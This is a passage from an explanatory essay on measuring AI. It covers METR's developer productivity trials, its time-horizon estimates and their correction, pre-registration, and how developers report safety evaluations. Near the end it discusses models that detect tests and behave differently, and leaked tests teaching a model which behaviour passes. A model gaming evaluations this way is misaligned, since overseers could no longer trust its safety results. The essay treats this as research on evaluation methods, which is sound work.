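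Time is a bigger obstacle than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than 2 percent of what the American income experiments cost, but it took four people more than a year. A larger trial would be harder to organize, and reliably detecting a 1.4-fold increase from a 7 percent success rate would require roughly 1,300 people in each group.

METR proposes running a laboratory trial about every six months to check whether quicker written tests still predict what people can do. Developers would keep using the written tests for each release and tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial showed the need. They would have to build those safeguards beforehand, since good ones take months. The plan also works only if a release can be reversed. A company can add a filter to a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall one that people have already downloaded.

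At least one newer trial has gone back to written plans. In 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with biologists who had PhDs. Those with the model averaged 0.64 out of 1, and those with only the internet averaged 0.37. The difference was significant, though even the best plans were not fully workable. The ratio of the two averages is only 1.7, compared with 2.53 for Opus 4, because experts do better without help. A regulator who compared the two ratios might wrongly conclude that the newer model was less useful.

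## METR's developer trial and its time-horizon estimates

OpenAI's framework also sets thresholds for AI's ability to improve itself, because a model that helps build its successors could leave less time to prepare for them. Two measurements by METR have shaped the debate about how fast AI is gaining this ability. In a randomized trial published in July 2025, AI slowed experienced programmers down. METR also keeps a running estimate of how long a task AI can complete, which has doubled every few months. METR has since called the trial's method unreliable and corrected a mathematical mistake in the running estimate.

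### Sixteen programmers and 246 tasks

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which METR paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to do their ordinary work on open-source software. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, programmers could use any AI tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

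Every programmer worked under both conditions, so one unusually fast person could not distort the comparison as easily as in a trial that randomizes people. The outcome was the percentage change in working time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The analysis also adjusted for how long the programmers had expected each task to take. The estimated slowdown was 19 percent, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent, so a task that took 100 minutes without AI would take 119 with it. The programmers had forecast 76 minutes, and after the trial they still believed that AI had cut the time to 80. Economics experts had predicted 61 minutes and machine learning experts 62.

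The interval only just excludes zero, so the evidence for a slowdown is fairly thin. The evidence that the programmers misjudged AI's effect is stronger, because even the low end of the interval is 22 points from the 20 percent saving they thought they had made. They timed their own work and knew when they were using AI, but they believed it was helping, so careless timing would probably have hidden a slowdown more often than it created one.

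Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence that five contributed to the slowdown, many of them specific to the setting. They warned that AI could still be useful in other kinds of work, and that later models or better ways of using the existing ones might speed up the same programmers. They also could not entirely rule out that the experiment's design had affected the result.

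News coverage generalized the finding further. Fortune presented it as a challenge to the prevailing story that AI makes workplaces more efficient, though the trial covered only software developers who knew their own code extremely well. In two earlier experiments, programmers completed set exercises 21 and 56 percent faster with AI. A company that wanted to know whether AI would help a new employee had little reason to prefer METR's result to those.

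### When programmers would not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that the trial's data give an unreliable picture of AI's effect, mainly because more programmers were refusing to take part if they had to do some of their work without AI. With AI, the returning programmers took an estimated 18 percent less time (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the new ones took an estimated 4 percent less (interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more).

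Programmers' choices could bias these figures at several points, starting with the decision to join. If AI saves some programmers 10 percent of their time and others 50 percent, and the second group declines to join, even a perfectly run trial of the rest will find a saving of 10 percent. METR had made it easier to decline by cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

Those who joined then chose which tasks to submit, and 30 to 50 percent of them said they had held some back because they did not want to do them without AI. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves no time on six of them and cuts the other four to half an hour each. All ten would take 20 hours without AI and 14 with it, a saving of 30 percent. If the programmer holds back two of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the saving on the remaining eight is 19 percent, and if the programmer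 holds back all four, it is zero. One participant told METR (2026) that they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

Some programmers also failed to finish tasks for which the coin flip had ruled out AI, and one finished none of them. Suppose that eight of ten tasks take an hour by hand and two take six hours, for an average of two hours. If the programmer abandons the two long ones, the average drops to one hour. If a similar set of tasks averaged an hour and a half with AI, AI would appear to have increased the time by 50 percent, when it had really reduced it by 25 percent. Adjusting for the programmers' forecasts would remove part of this error, but only if the forecasts were good.

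The abandoned tasks resemble the couples who left the Seattle-Denver experiment. In both studies, people were more likely to drop out of the less attractive condition, so the two groups stopped being comparable. Programmers also withheld some tasks before random assignment, which caused a different problem. The comparison between submitted tasks with and without AI was still fair, but those tasks no longer represented the programmers' work. Cain and Wissoker at least knew how many couples had left each group and could make assumptions about them, whereas METR had no list of the withheld tasks.

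All three kinds of selection probably made AI look less helpful than it was, so METR thinks the true saving was probably larger than its estimates. The change since early 2025 supports this. If the two estimates are treated as independent, chance alone would produce a shift from 19 percent slower to 18 percent faster only about one time in 40. The comparison is rough because the first figure covers all 16 original programmers and the second only the ten who returned. Still, AI probably helped experienced programmers by early 2026, although the trial provides little evidence of how much.

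Timing tasks had also become harder. Programmers often did something else while an AI agent worked on a task, so the hours they reported for each task were less reliable. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that newer models do seem to speed programmers up, but calls this way of measuring the speedup unreliable. Some readers missed that caveat. According to *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post about the update, people were soon claiming that the follow-up had found an 18 percent productivity boost.

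METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials that give everyone the same tasks. It could also assign each programmer to work entirely with or without AI, which would stop people from holding back particular tasks but might lead even more to refuse to join. METR has begun to use other evidence too, including internal data from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

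### How a time horizon works

The time horizon measures AI working alone. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines it as the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes in 50% of attempts. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and records their times, then has each model attempt the same tasks several times. A two-hour horizon therefore indicates how hard a task the model can manage, though the model may finish that task in minutes.

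METR fits a curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks towards failure on long ones. If h is the horizon and t the length of a task, the curve gives the odds of success as:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

Here p is the probability of success, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. Suppose a model passes eight of ten half-hour tasks, five of ten two-hour tasks and two of ten eight-hour tasks. The curve with h = 2 hours and β = 1 fits these results exactly. For the half-hour tasks, h/t is 4, so the odds of success are four to one, or 80 percent. For the eight-hour tasks, the odds are one to four, or 20 percent. The model's 50 percent horizon is two hours, but the longest task it would complete 80 percent of the time is only half an hour. Real results are messier, so METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable.

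The 50% success rate is an average over different tasks as well as over repeated attempts. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

The horizon also helps explain the slowdown in the developer trial. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models the programmers used, had a horizon of about an hour, while their tasks averaged two hours. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people who are new to the code, and a newcomer would probably have needed much longer than two hours for the programmers' tasks. A model could do well on METR's time-horizon tasks and still be of little help to someone who had worked on a large project for five years.

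The first paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the trend continued and carried over to real work, AI would be able to do many software tasks that take people a month within five years. *How do you measure an AI boom?* (The Star, April 2026) reported that optimists cited the chart as evidence that human-level AI was close, that people worried about safety cited it as evidence of approaching catastrophe, and that chief executives had changed their strategies because of what AI might eventually replace. The chart covers mainly programming and AI research and does not measure jobs lost or the chance of an AI takeover. In a January note on the chart's limitations, METR (2026) says that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer.

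### A new set of tasks

In January 2026 METR revised the tasks. METR (2026) describes adding 73, removing 15 and updating 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228. It replaced or changed tasks whose instructions were confusing, whose scoring was faulty or which a model could pass by cheating. These are the estimates before and after the revision, in minutes, with their 95 percent intervals:

| Model | Old tasks | New tasks | Change |
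|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4 to 16) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | +11% |

Each new estimate except the one for the old GPT-4 lies well within the earlier interval. But the estimates mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which made progress look faster. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the implied yearly growth in the horizon from about 4.6-fold to almost sevenfold. METR attributes the difference mainly to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks, and says it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

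Long tasks were still scarce. The new set had 31 that would take a person eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. Such estimates are rough, and METR later calculated that 80 percent of them fall within a factor of four of the true length.

### The correction of March 2026

On 20 February 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart, with the longest time horizon so far. Five days later Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that the latest results had turned the mood "from feverish to panicked". On 3 March METR said on its results page that it had corrected a mistake affecting its measurements.

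The mistake was in how METR fitted the curves. Its program scored each curve by how well it fitted the data, minus a penalty proportional to β², which favoured flatter curves. Statisticians use this technique, called regularization, to stop a model from following random noise too closely, but METR had no good reason to favour flatter curves.

A flatter curve can change the horizon a lot when a model succeeds at most of the tasks. Suppose the longest tasks take one hour and a model passes 80 percent of them, or odds of four to one. With β at 1, the curve reaches even odds at four hours. With β at 0.9, it reaches them at about 4.7 hours with the same results. The penalty therefore lengthened the horizons of strong models and tended to shorten those of weak ones, and both errors made progress look faster than it was.

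In a technical note of 20 March, METR (2026) says that the correction shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. The corrected figure for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, so the original could have been as high as 15 hours. At a doubling time of 131 days, that difference equals about six weeks of progress. The 95 percent interval is far wider than this difference. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives it as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

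METR did not state in the note who found the mistake or when, so the delay between discovery and announcement is unknown. It published the new figures 11 days after its first estimate for Opus 4.6 and about a year after it first published the method.

METR also used the note to look for other weak points, and several mattered more than the mistake. When METR counted every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had improved, because those few failures had been making the whole curve flatter. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut the horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Exposure to the answers in training could have explained this drop, but Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorized the ones responsible for most of the gap. Correcting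 for errors in the human times might lower the original 12-hour figure by 25 to 40 percent, though METR was very unsure of this.

Outside researchers have also reanalysed the chart. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

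In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined the human task times, which METR had averaged over successful attempts only. Including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, so not every correction makes AI look weaker. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent throughout the analysis. An error that makes every horizon a third too long leaves the growth rate unchanged, so the trend is more reliable than the figure for any one model. An error that grows with task length would change the growth rate, however, and ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had introduced one by using more skilled people for the harder tasks.

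### Where the tasks run out

In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, none of which took longer than 30 hours. To find where a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. Once a model passes nearly every task, the results show that its horizon is long but set almost no upper limit on it. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was already 66 hours, more than twice the length of the longest task.

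METR published new estimates on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities AI needs for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) puts the horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original doubling time of seven months. In January, Cotra expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026 and gave a one in five chance that it would pass 40 hours.

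METR could measure a horizon that long only because it had added much longer tasks. It also added tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A computer can check all of the original tasks, and developers can train a model intensively on work of that kind. A week-long horizon on those tasks therefore does not show that AI can do a week of research that requires deciding what is worth trying.

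### Why this correction came sooner

METR corrected its curves after about a year, while checks on the negative income tax findings took much longer. The first journal article on the marriage finding appeared in 1977. Cain and Wissoker first reported their reanalysis in 1988, and the same journal published it in 1990, 13 years after the original article. The check that exposed the imbalance between the Seattle groups took 48 years.

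Part of the reason is that METR had made a mistake that anyone could confirm from the equation. The dispute over marriage depended on judgements about missing couples and the length of the plans, and Hannan and Tuma never accepted that they had been wrong. The closest equivalent in METR's work is the choice of tasks, which METR considers the largest source of uncertainty. A correction can't settle which tasks to use, because there is no agreed list of the tasks that matter.

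METR also had to repeat its analysis for each new model it added. The mistake affected the newest models most, so it mattered more as AI improved. The Seattle-Denver researchers, by contrast, had no more couples to study after finishing their report. METR also publishes its data and analysis code, which let outsiders test the human task times and the shape of the curve. Nobody could check Hum and Simpson's Manitoba figures this way.

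METR can collect new data with far less time and money than the negative income tax researchers needed. Testing a model takes about 1,000 attempts at tasks and a week or two of work, while repeating the Seattle-Denver experiment would have taken years and tens of millions of dollars. METR loses this advantage when the measurement depends on people. It began its second developer trial a month after publishing the first, but programmers had already become so used to AI that many were no longer willing to do some of their tasks without it for comparison.

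## Which safeguards would have caught which errors

Most errors in the income and arrest experiments were harder to see than the mistake in METR's curves, because they involved which results the researchers emphasized, which families enrolled, or which records survived. Pre-registration, one of the reforms social scientists endorse most widely, would have caught some of these errors, but not the failed random assignment in Seattle.

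### What a pre-registration fixes

Researchers pre-register a study by publicly recording their plan before they see the data. The plan covers their hypotheses, main outcome, sample, exclusion criteria and statistical test. A registry dates the plan and keeps the original so that readers can compare it with the published study. Vaccaro (2026) notes in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that medicine adopted the practice first. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and now lists more than half a million studies.

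Researchers may still run analyses they did not plan, but they label them exploratory, meaning that the results suggest a hypothesis without testing it. If they change the plan for the main result, they say what they changed and why, and ideally whether they had already seen the results. Active Site, for example, lowered the passing mark for one laboratory task after its trial, but before anyone knew how the two groups had done.

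A plan can also allow choices that depend on early data, as long as it sets the rule in advance. In one of Vaccaro's examples, researchers switch to harder questions they have already chosen if a model gets more than 90 percent right in a pilot test.

The date of a plan matters as much as its content, because a reader needs to know that the plan came before the data. The plan for *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, covers details such as how to fill in missing values, and the paper lists its departures from the plan. According to the paper, the plan's time stamp is earlier than the date the manuscript went online, but that alone shows only that the plan came before publication.

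### Eighteen marriage ratios

The Seattle-Denver report on marriage is a good example of why a plan has to be specific. It gave separate estimates for three ethnic groups, three guarantee levels and two lengths of plan, which makes 18 ratios of treatment to control breakups. Suppose that a guaranteed income had no effect on any marriage, and that the researchers tested each ratio at the usual 5 percent level. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be:

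1 − 0.95¹⁸ = 0.60, or 60 percent

The tests were not independent. Cain and Wissoker explain in a table note that the original researchers applied a constant adjustment to the five-year ratios to get the three-year ratios, rather than estimating those separately for each guarantee, so a fluke in one would carry over to the other. All the ratios for an ethnic group also relied on the same control couples. If the white control couples happened to separate unusually rarely, all six ratios for white couples would be too high.

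This lowers the chance of at least one false positive, but makes false positives more likely to come in clusters, which can look like confirmation. If the six ratios in each ethnic group always rose and fell together, there would in effect be only three tests, and the chance of at least one false positive would be 14 percent. The true chance is between 14 and 60 percent.

Both critics and advocates could also find support in the 18 ratios. Critics could cite the 82 percent increase in breakups among white couples on the lowest five-year guarantee. Advocates could cite the three-year plans with the highest guarantee, where breakups were 15 to 31 percent less common than among the controls. Analysts could also choose between the first six months, the first two years, the first three years and the whole trial, giving them 72 possible results instead of 18.

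Over the first three years alone, couples on five-year plans appeared to separate much more often than those on three-year plans. But when Cain and Wissoker used all the years of data, couples on five-year plans separated about 5 percent less often. The margin of error ran from about 22 percent less often to 16 percent more often, so they saw no reason to single out the longer plans.

Naming one main result in advance, such as the average across all the plans and ethnic groups, would have been a better safeguard than correcting for 18 tests. That average was a 20 percent increase, and it would have become the best-known number instead of 40 to 60 percent. Correcting for 18 tests would have worked poorly because the Bonferroni rule would have required each effect to be about three standard errors from zero, and even real effects would rarely reach that in groups this small.

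Nobody could have registered such a plan in 1970, however, because nobody expected the finding. Robert Spiegelman, who directed the research, later wrote that the experiment's designers had considered only how much people would work. If they had registered a plan about work, the marriage result would have counted as exploratory, and the Senate would have known it was a hypothesis.

By August 1976 the researchers had results for the first 24 months. Before analysing the third year, they could have registered a second plan, predicting that couples with a guaranteed income would continue to separate more often than control couples. Among white couples the increase disappeared in the third year, so the prediction would have failed its first test, although one year of data was too little to refute it.

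### Which check catches which error

The table sets the main errors in this history against the safeguards that might have caught them.

| Error | Example | Would pre-registration catch it? | Other safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of subgroup and time window | Emphasis on five-year plans in Seattle-Denver | Yes, if the plan names one main result | Publish every subgroup; test the finding on new data |
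| Failed random assignment | Seattle | No | Balance test; separate results for each site |
| Attrition | Couples in Seattle-Denver | Partly: it fixes how to treat missing people | Trace the people who left; show results under several assumptions |
| Lost data | Manitoba | Partly: it reveals that planned results never appeared | Money for archiving; public data and code |
| One site taken for many | Minneapolis | No | Trials in several places; replication |
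| Mistake in the calculation | METR's curves | Rarely | Public code; independent reanalysis |

The Seattle researchers could have exactly followed a plan that specified the right comparison within each income and ethnic group, the right years and a single main outcome. Their answer could still have been biased, because men in the treatment group were earning about 40 percent less than those in the control group before the first payment.

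A balance test would have caught this. In Riddell and Riddell's tests, the gap in men's earnings is 11 times its standard error in Seattle but less than half its standard error in Denver. The original researchers had collected these earnings data before they published anything about marriage, so the test would have taken almost no extra work. A pre-registration could have required the test, but only if someone had thought to include it.

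Balance tests can also produce false alarms. Riddell and Riddell compared six characteristics for men and six for women in each city. With 12 independent tests, a randomized trial would show at least one significant difference 46 percent of the time. To allow for this, the Bonferroni rule requires a difference of about 2.9 standard errors. Seattle still fails by a wide margin, but the largest differences in Gary are about 2.5 standard errors, so Gary would pass. The layoffs that hit Gary during enrolment are a reason to distrust its results, but the evidence that random assignment failed is much weaker there than in Seattle.

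Reporting each city's results separately would also have signaled a possible problem. If the researchers had used Denver to test the effect found in Seattle, they would have had about a 78 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as Seattle's. Denver's small, non-significant increase would not have proved the Seattle result wrong, but it would have been a reason to look for a problem.

Planning helps less with attrition. Groeneveld, Hannan and Tuma tried assuming that couples who left the study separated at two to ten times the rate of those who stayed. Cain and Wissoker assumed that leavers' separation rate was only somewhat higher among control couples, and lower among couples on NIT plans. Pre-registration could have committed each team to an assumption before it saw the effect on the results, but would not have shown which assumption was true.

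The missing couples could have caused a large error. About 20 percent of control couples and 12 percent of NIT couples left the study. Suppose that, among those who remained, 20 percent of control couples and 22.5 percent of NIT couples separated. If all the missing NIT couples separated and none of the missing controls did, the payments would have increased breakups by about 16 percentage points. In the opposite case, they would have reduced breakups by about 16 points. These extremes are unrealistic, but narrowing the range without guesswork would have required tracing the missing couples.

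A clear record of the sample would have helped later researchers too. Riddell and Riddell could not work out which households the early Denver studies had used. One article from 1980 gives 1,597 households, another implies about 1,654, and their own sample has 1,503. They found no document that states the starting sample and lists the exclusions. They also found that the organizers had moved some Denver families from the control group to a treatment plan during the trial. A pre-registration with a list of departures from it would have recorded the starting sample, the exclusions and these moves.

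### Does pre-registration work in practice?

A large project that repeated published psychology experiments showed that the field badly needed better checks. According to Vaccaro, 97 percent of the original studies reported statistically significant results, but only 36 percent of the replications did, and the replications' effects were about half as large. Similar projects in economics also found smaller effects and fewer significant results than the original studies.

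Despite these numbers, the other effects may still be real. Suppose a replication has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of the published size. If the true effect is half as large, the replication has only about a 29 percent chance of finding a significant result. Replication programmes are therefore better at correcting the size of an effect than at showing there is none. The five arrest trials that followed Minneapolis also reduced the estimated benefit without eliminating it.

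The evidence for pre-registration itself is encouraging but weaker. Vaccaro cites research in which pre-registered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies, as expected if pre-registration stops researchers from picking the best of many results. But researchers usually choose whether to register, and those who do may be more careful in other ways.

Recent trials of cash payments show the benefit of pre-registration more concretely. Riddell and Riddell describe three American experiments from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic that found no effect on any of a long list of pre-registered outcomes. One experiment asked participants about their relationships with their partners. With so many outcomes, a few would probably have looked significant by chance, and a team without a pre-registered plan could have written its paper about those. The experiments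 gave people single payments of $500 to $2,000 while the government was also sending help, so they provide little evidence about how a permanent NIT would affect marriages.

Weak compliance can undo these benefits. Researchers can explore the data first and then register only the analysis that worked. In a template for AI experiments, Vaccaro asks researchers to confirm that data collection has not begun and to disclose their pilot tests, but concedes that they can still lie. Even honest researchers can register a plan too vague to bind them. A promise to "study marital stability" in Seattle and Denver would have allowed all 18 ratios and every time window. Readers will also miss an undisclosed change unless they open the original plan.

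Another objection is that plans can be too rigid. A researcher may realize halfway through that the planned analysis is poor and still have to report it. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a post on a statistics blog, adds that people who build predictive models often don't mind which type of model they use, so making them choose one in advance can be needlessly restrictive.

Researchers who register a plan can still report unexpected findings, as long as they say the findings were unexpected. Some critics also worry that registered plans discourage such discoveries, and the marriage finding supports them to some extent, because a team that looked only at registered outcomes would never have noticed it. Labeling that finding as unexpected would have improved the 1978 debate.

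### Undisclosed choices in experiments with AI

Vaccaro argues that pre-registration matters more when experiments are cheap and fast. Trying ten versions of the Seattle-Denver experiment would have cost ten times as much, but someone studying an AI model can try ten versions in an afternoon and publish one. Some researchers think pre-registration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because anyone who doubts the result can run it again. However, people who rerun the public code can only reproduce the published version, and they can't tell from it that nine others were tried.

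To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro tested whether AI models are prone to anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. The experiment used every combination of nine models, three system prompts, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for unusual answers:

9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 versions

Vaccaro scored each version on a scale where zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from below zero, where the anchor pushed estimates away, to above 1. A researcher could have defended choosing versions that showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse.

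The range is probably wider than in most published research, because each version used a single question. Averaging the answers to all five questions would narrow it. Some of the spread may also reflect real differences between models. Even so, readers can learn little from a claim that "AI models show anchoring" unless they know how many versions the researcher tried.

In a safety evaluation, developers may be tempted to search too little for effective prompts. A developer that wants to release a model may be happy with a low score, which it can get by trying a single clumsy prompt. Attackers will look for the prompt that works best, so testers should too. A good plan therefore sets a minimum amount of searching.

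It should also keep the tasks used for the search separate from those used for the final score. Suppose ten prompts each have a true success rate of 60 percent, and testers try each one on its own random sample of 200 tasks. The best of the ten will score about 65 percent on average, purely by luck. Testing the chosen prompt on new tasks removes this advantage.

### A sample plan for one test

The plan below is for an imaginary test of whether a model can break into practice computers. The developer's safety framework sets the threshold at 65 percent of tasks solved.

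| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Model version | Model A, build 12, with its training to refuse requests removed. A digital fingerprint identifies the exact file. |
| Tasks | An outside team will draw 200 practice computers at random from a pool of 1,000. The developer will not see them before the test. |
| Prompts | The testers will use one prompt, with the full text attached. They chose it after trying 12 on 40 other tasks, and they attach those results. |
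| Number of attempts | The model will get ten attempts at each task, each lasting up to four hours, with the attached list of tools. |
| Scoring | The model solves a task if at least one attempt retrieves a hidden code. A program will check the code. |
| Threshold | The developer will apply its stricter safeguards unless the model solves 116 tasks or fewer. |
| Stopping rule | The testers will complete all 2,000 attempts, whatever the early results. They will repeat an attempt only if the log shows a server fault. |
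| Departures | The testers will list every change, the reason for it and whether they had seen any scores. |

The limit is 116 because a model that solves 116 of 200 tasks scores 58 percent, and the upper end of its 95 percent interval is just below the 65 percent threshold. At 117, the interval includes the threshold.

This rule is deliberately cautious. A model with a true success rate of 65 percent would avoid the stricter safeguards only about 2 percent of the time, but a model with a true rate of 60 percent, which is below the threshold, would trigger them 69 percent of the time. With 800 tasks and the same 95 percent interval, that false alarm rate would fall to about 17 percent. A developer that wants fewer false alarms should therefore pay for more tasks before the test rather than argue about the margin of error afterwards.

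The plan does not establish that 65 percent is the right threshold. That depends on how much harm a model at that level could do, which the test does not measure.

### What developers report about their tests

Published reports on AI models contain much less detail than this plan. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist of 28 items for reports on chemical and biological tests. A developer following it would report the exact model version, the methods testers used to get the best performance, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. The developer would also state what result would have changed its conclusion, and whether it registered this in advance. The checklist covers the quality of the report, so a developer could meet every item and still have run a poor test.

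In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the reports specified a result that would have proved its conclusion wrong or gave full details of how the testers had tried to bring out the model's abilities. For a virology test that all three included, only the Gemini report gave labelled confidence intervals, but it left out the scores of human experts. The reviewers had all helped to write the checklist, and the developers had published their reports before it existed. The reports were also among the most detailed available at the time.

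An independent re-run found a difference between two models that OpenAI's own test had not shown. OpenAI had used a version of the virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59 percent. SecureBio, which designed the test, later gave both models its recommended version, in which they must find every correct answer. o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. OpenAI had disclosed the format but not how it might affect the result, so a reader of its report could have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

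The gaps go beyond biology. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of the combinations of model, test and measure, 96.5 percent lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 180 model-test pairs reported by both developers and outsiders, the developers gave none of these settings and the outsiders gave an average of 16.6 percent.

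Independent checks were also rare. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2 percent of model-test pairs. In the 181 cases where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5 percent in 94. Some of these differences may be noise, because the threshold does not account for sampling error. If two teams tested the same model, with a true success rate of 60 percent, on separate random samples of 200 tasks, their scores would differ by more than five points about 31 percent of the time.

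Reuel and colleagues also included a field for pre-registration links, which was empty for all 635 tests in their collection. This probably understates how often researchers register plans, because the other sources the collection draws on may not record such links. Still, it suggests that readers of a published score can rarely find a plan to compare it with. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues, two of whom work at the EU's AI Office, had already proposed a protocol for registering and reporting AI evaluations.

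Error bars need an explanation of what uncertainty they measure. Suppose a model always solves half of 200 tasks and never solves the other half. It will score exactly 50 percent in every run, so an interval based on repeated runs will have zero width. But if the 200 tasks are a random sample of the tasks that matter, the margin of error is still about 7 points either way, and reducing it takes more tasks rather than more runs. Reporting "50 percent, plus or minus zero" would therefore mislead readers about the model's ability, even though it describes the runs correctly.

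### Where the comparison with social experiments fails

AI researchers can re-run an evaluation cheaply, an advantage the income researchers never had. A re-run repeats the same tasks with the same model, so it is not what social scientists call a replication. It can expose a scoring mistake or a lucky run, but if the tasks were badly chosen, an outside team that re-runs them will get the same wrong answer.

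Vaccaro notes that companies sometimes update a model without changing its name, so a different score a month later could mean that the first result was wrong or that the model changed. If anyone can download the model, testers can use a file fingerprint to check that they have the same version. For other models, outsiders depend on the company to keep the old version running, and the best they can do alone is save every prompt and answer.

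Tests can also leak into the data that developers use to train later models, so a model may have seen the questions and answers before it is tested. The families in Denver could not have prepared for their experiment in this way. If a model has memorized 20 percent of the tasks and can solve half of the others, it will score 60 percent instead of 50. In a capability test, that makes the model look more dangerous than it is. A leaked behaviour test could instead make the model look safer than it is, because the model may have learned which behaviour passes.

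Pre-registration is supposed to provide openness, but a public plan with the full prompts and tasks could end up in the next model's training data, and for some biological tests it could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report and show them to an independent body, such as a government safety institute, which then confirms this in the report. Reed and colleagues argue that developers could usually publish at least one example question, with parts blacked out if necessary.

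A developer can also keep a plan secret and publish its digital fingerprint, a short code that a program calculates from the file. Changing even one comma produces a different code, so an auditor who later receives the plan can confirm that nobody has altered it. But a developer could deposit ten plans with different thresholds and show the auditor only the one that the model passed, so the registry would have to list every plan the developer deposited for the test.

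The hardest problem is a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. The income experiments had a milder version of this problem, since families knew that the payments would end. In both cases, a larger sample makes the estimate more precise, but it is still an estimate of behavior during the test rather than under a permanent policy or in ordinary use. If a model recognizes an AI test every time, every laboratory that repeats the test may get the same reassuring result.

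Testers can check whether a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test by making some tasks obviously artificial and others as close as possible to ordinary use. If the model misbehaves in 1 percent of the artificial tasks and 5 percent of the realistic ones, they should not trust the lower figure. If the rates are equal, the model may be behaving consistently, or it may have recognized both kinds of task as tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes more generally that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. Pre-registration can stop a developer from moving the threshold after a bad score, but a model that meets the threshold may still be unsafe.

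## Reporting results to the people who must decide

Critics blamed federal officials in 1970 for releasing New Jersey's work results too early, and in 1978 critics blamed officials for saying too little about the marriage results from Seattle and Denver. Early results may be wrong, but a delay may look like an attempt to hide them. Agencies can avoid part of this problem by deciding who will receive the results, and when, before anyone knows what they are.

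### What the auditors recommended in 1981

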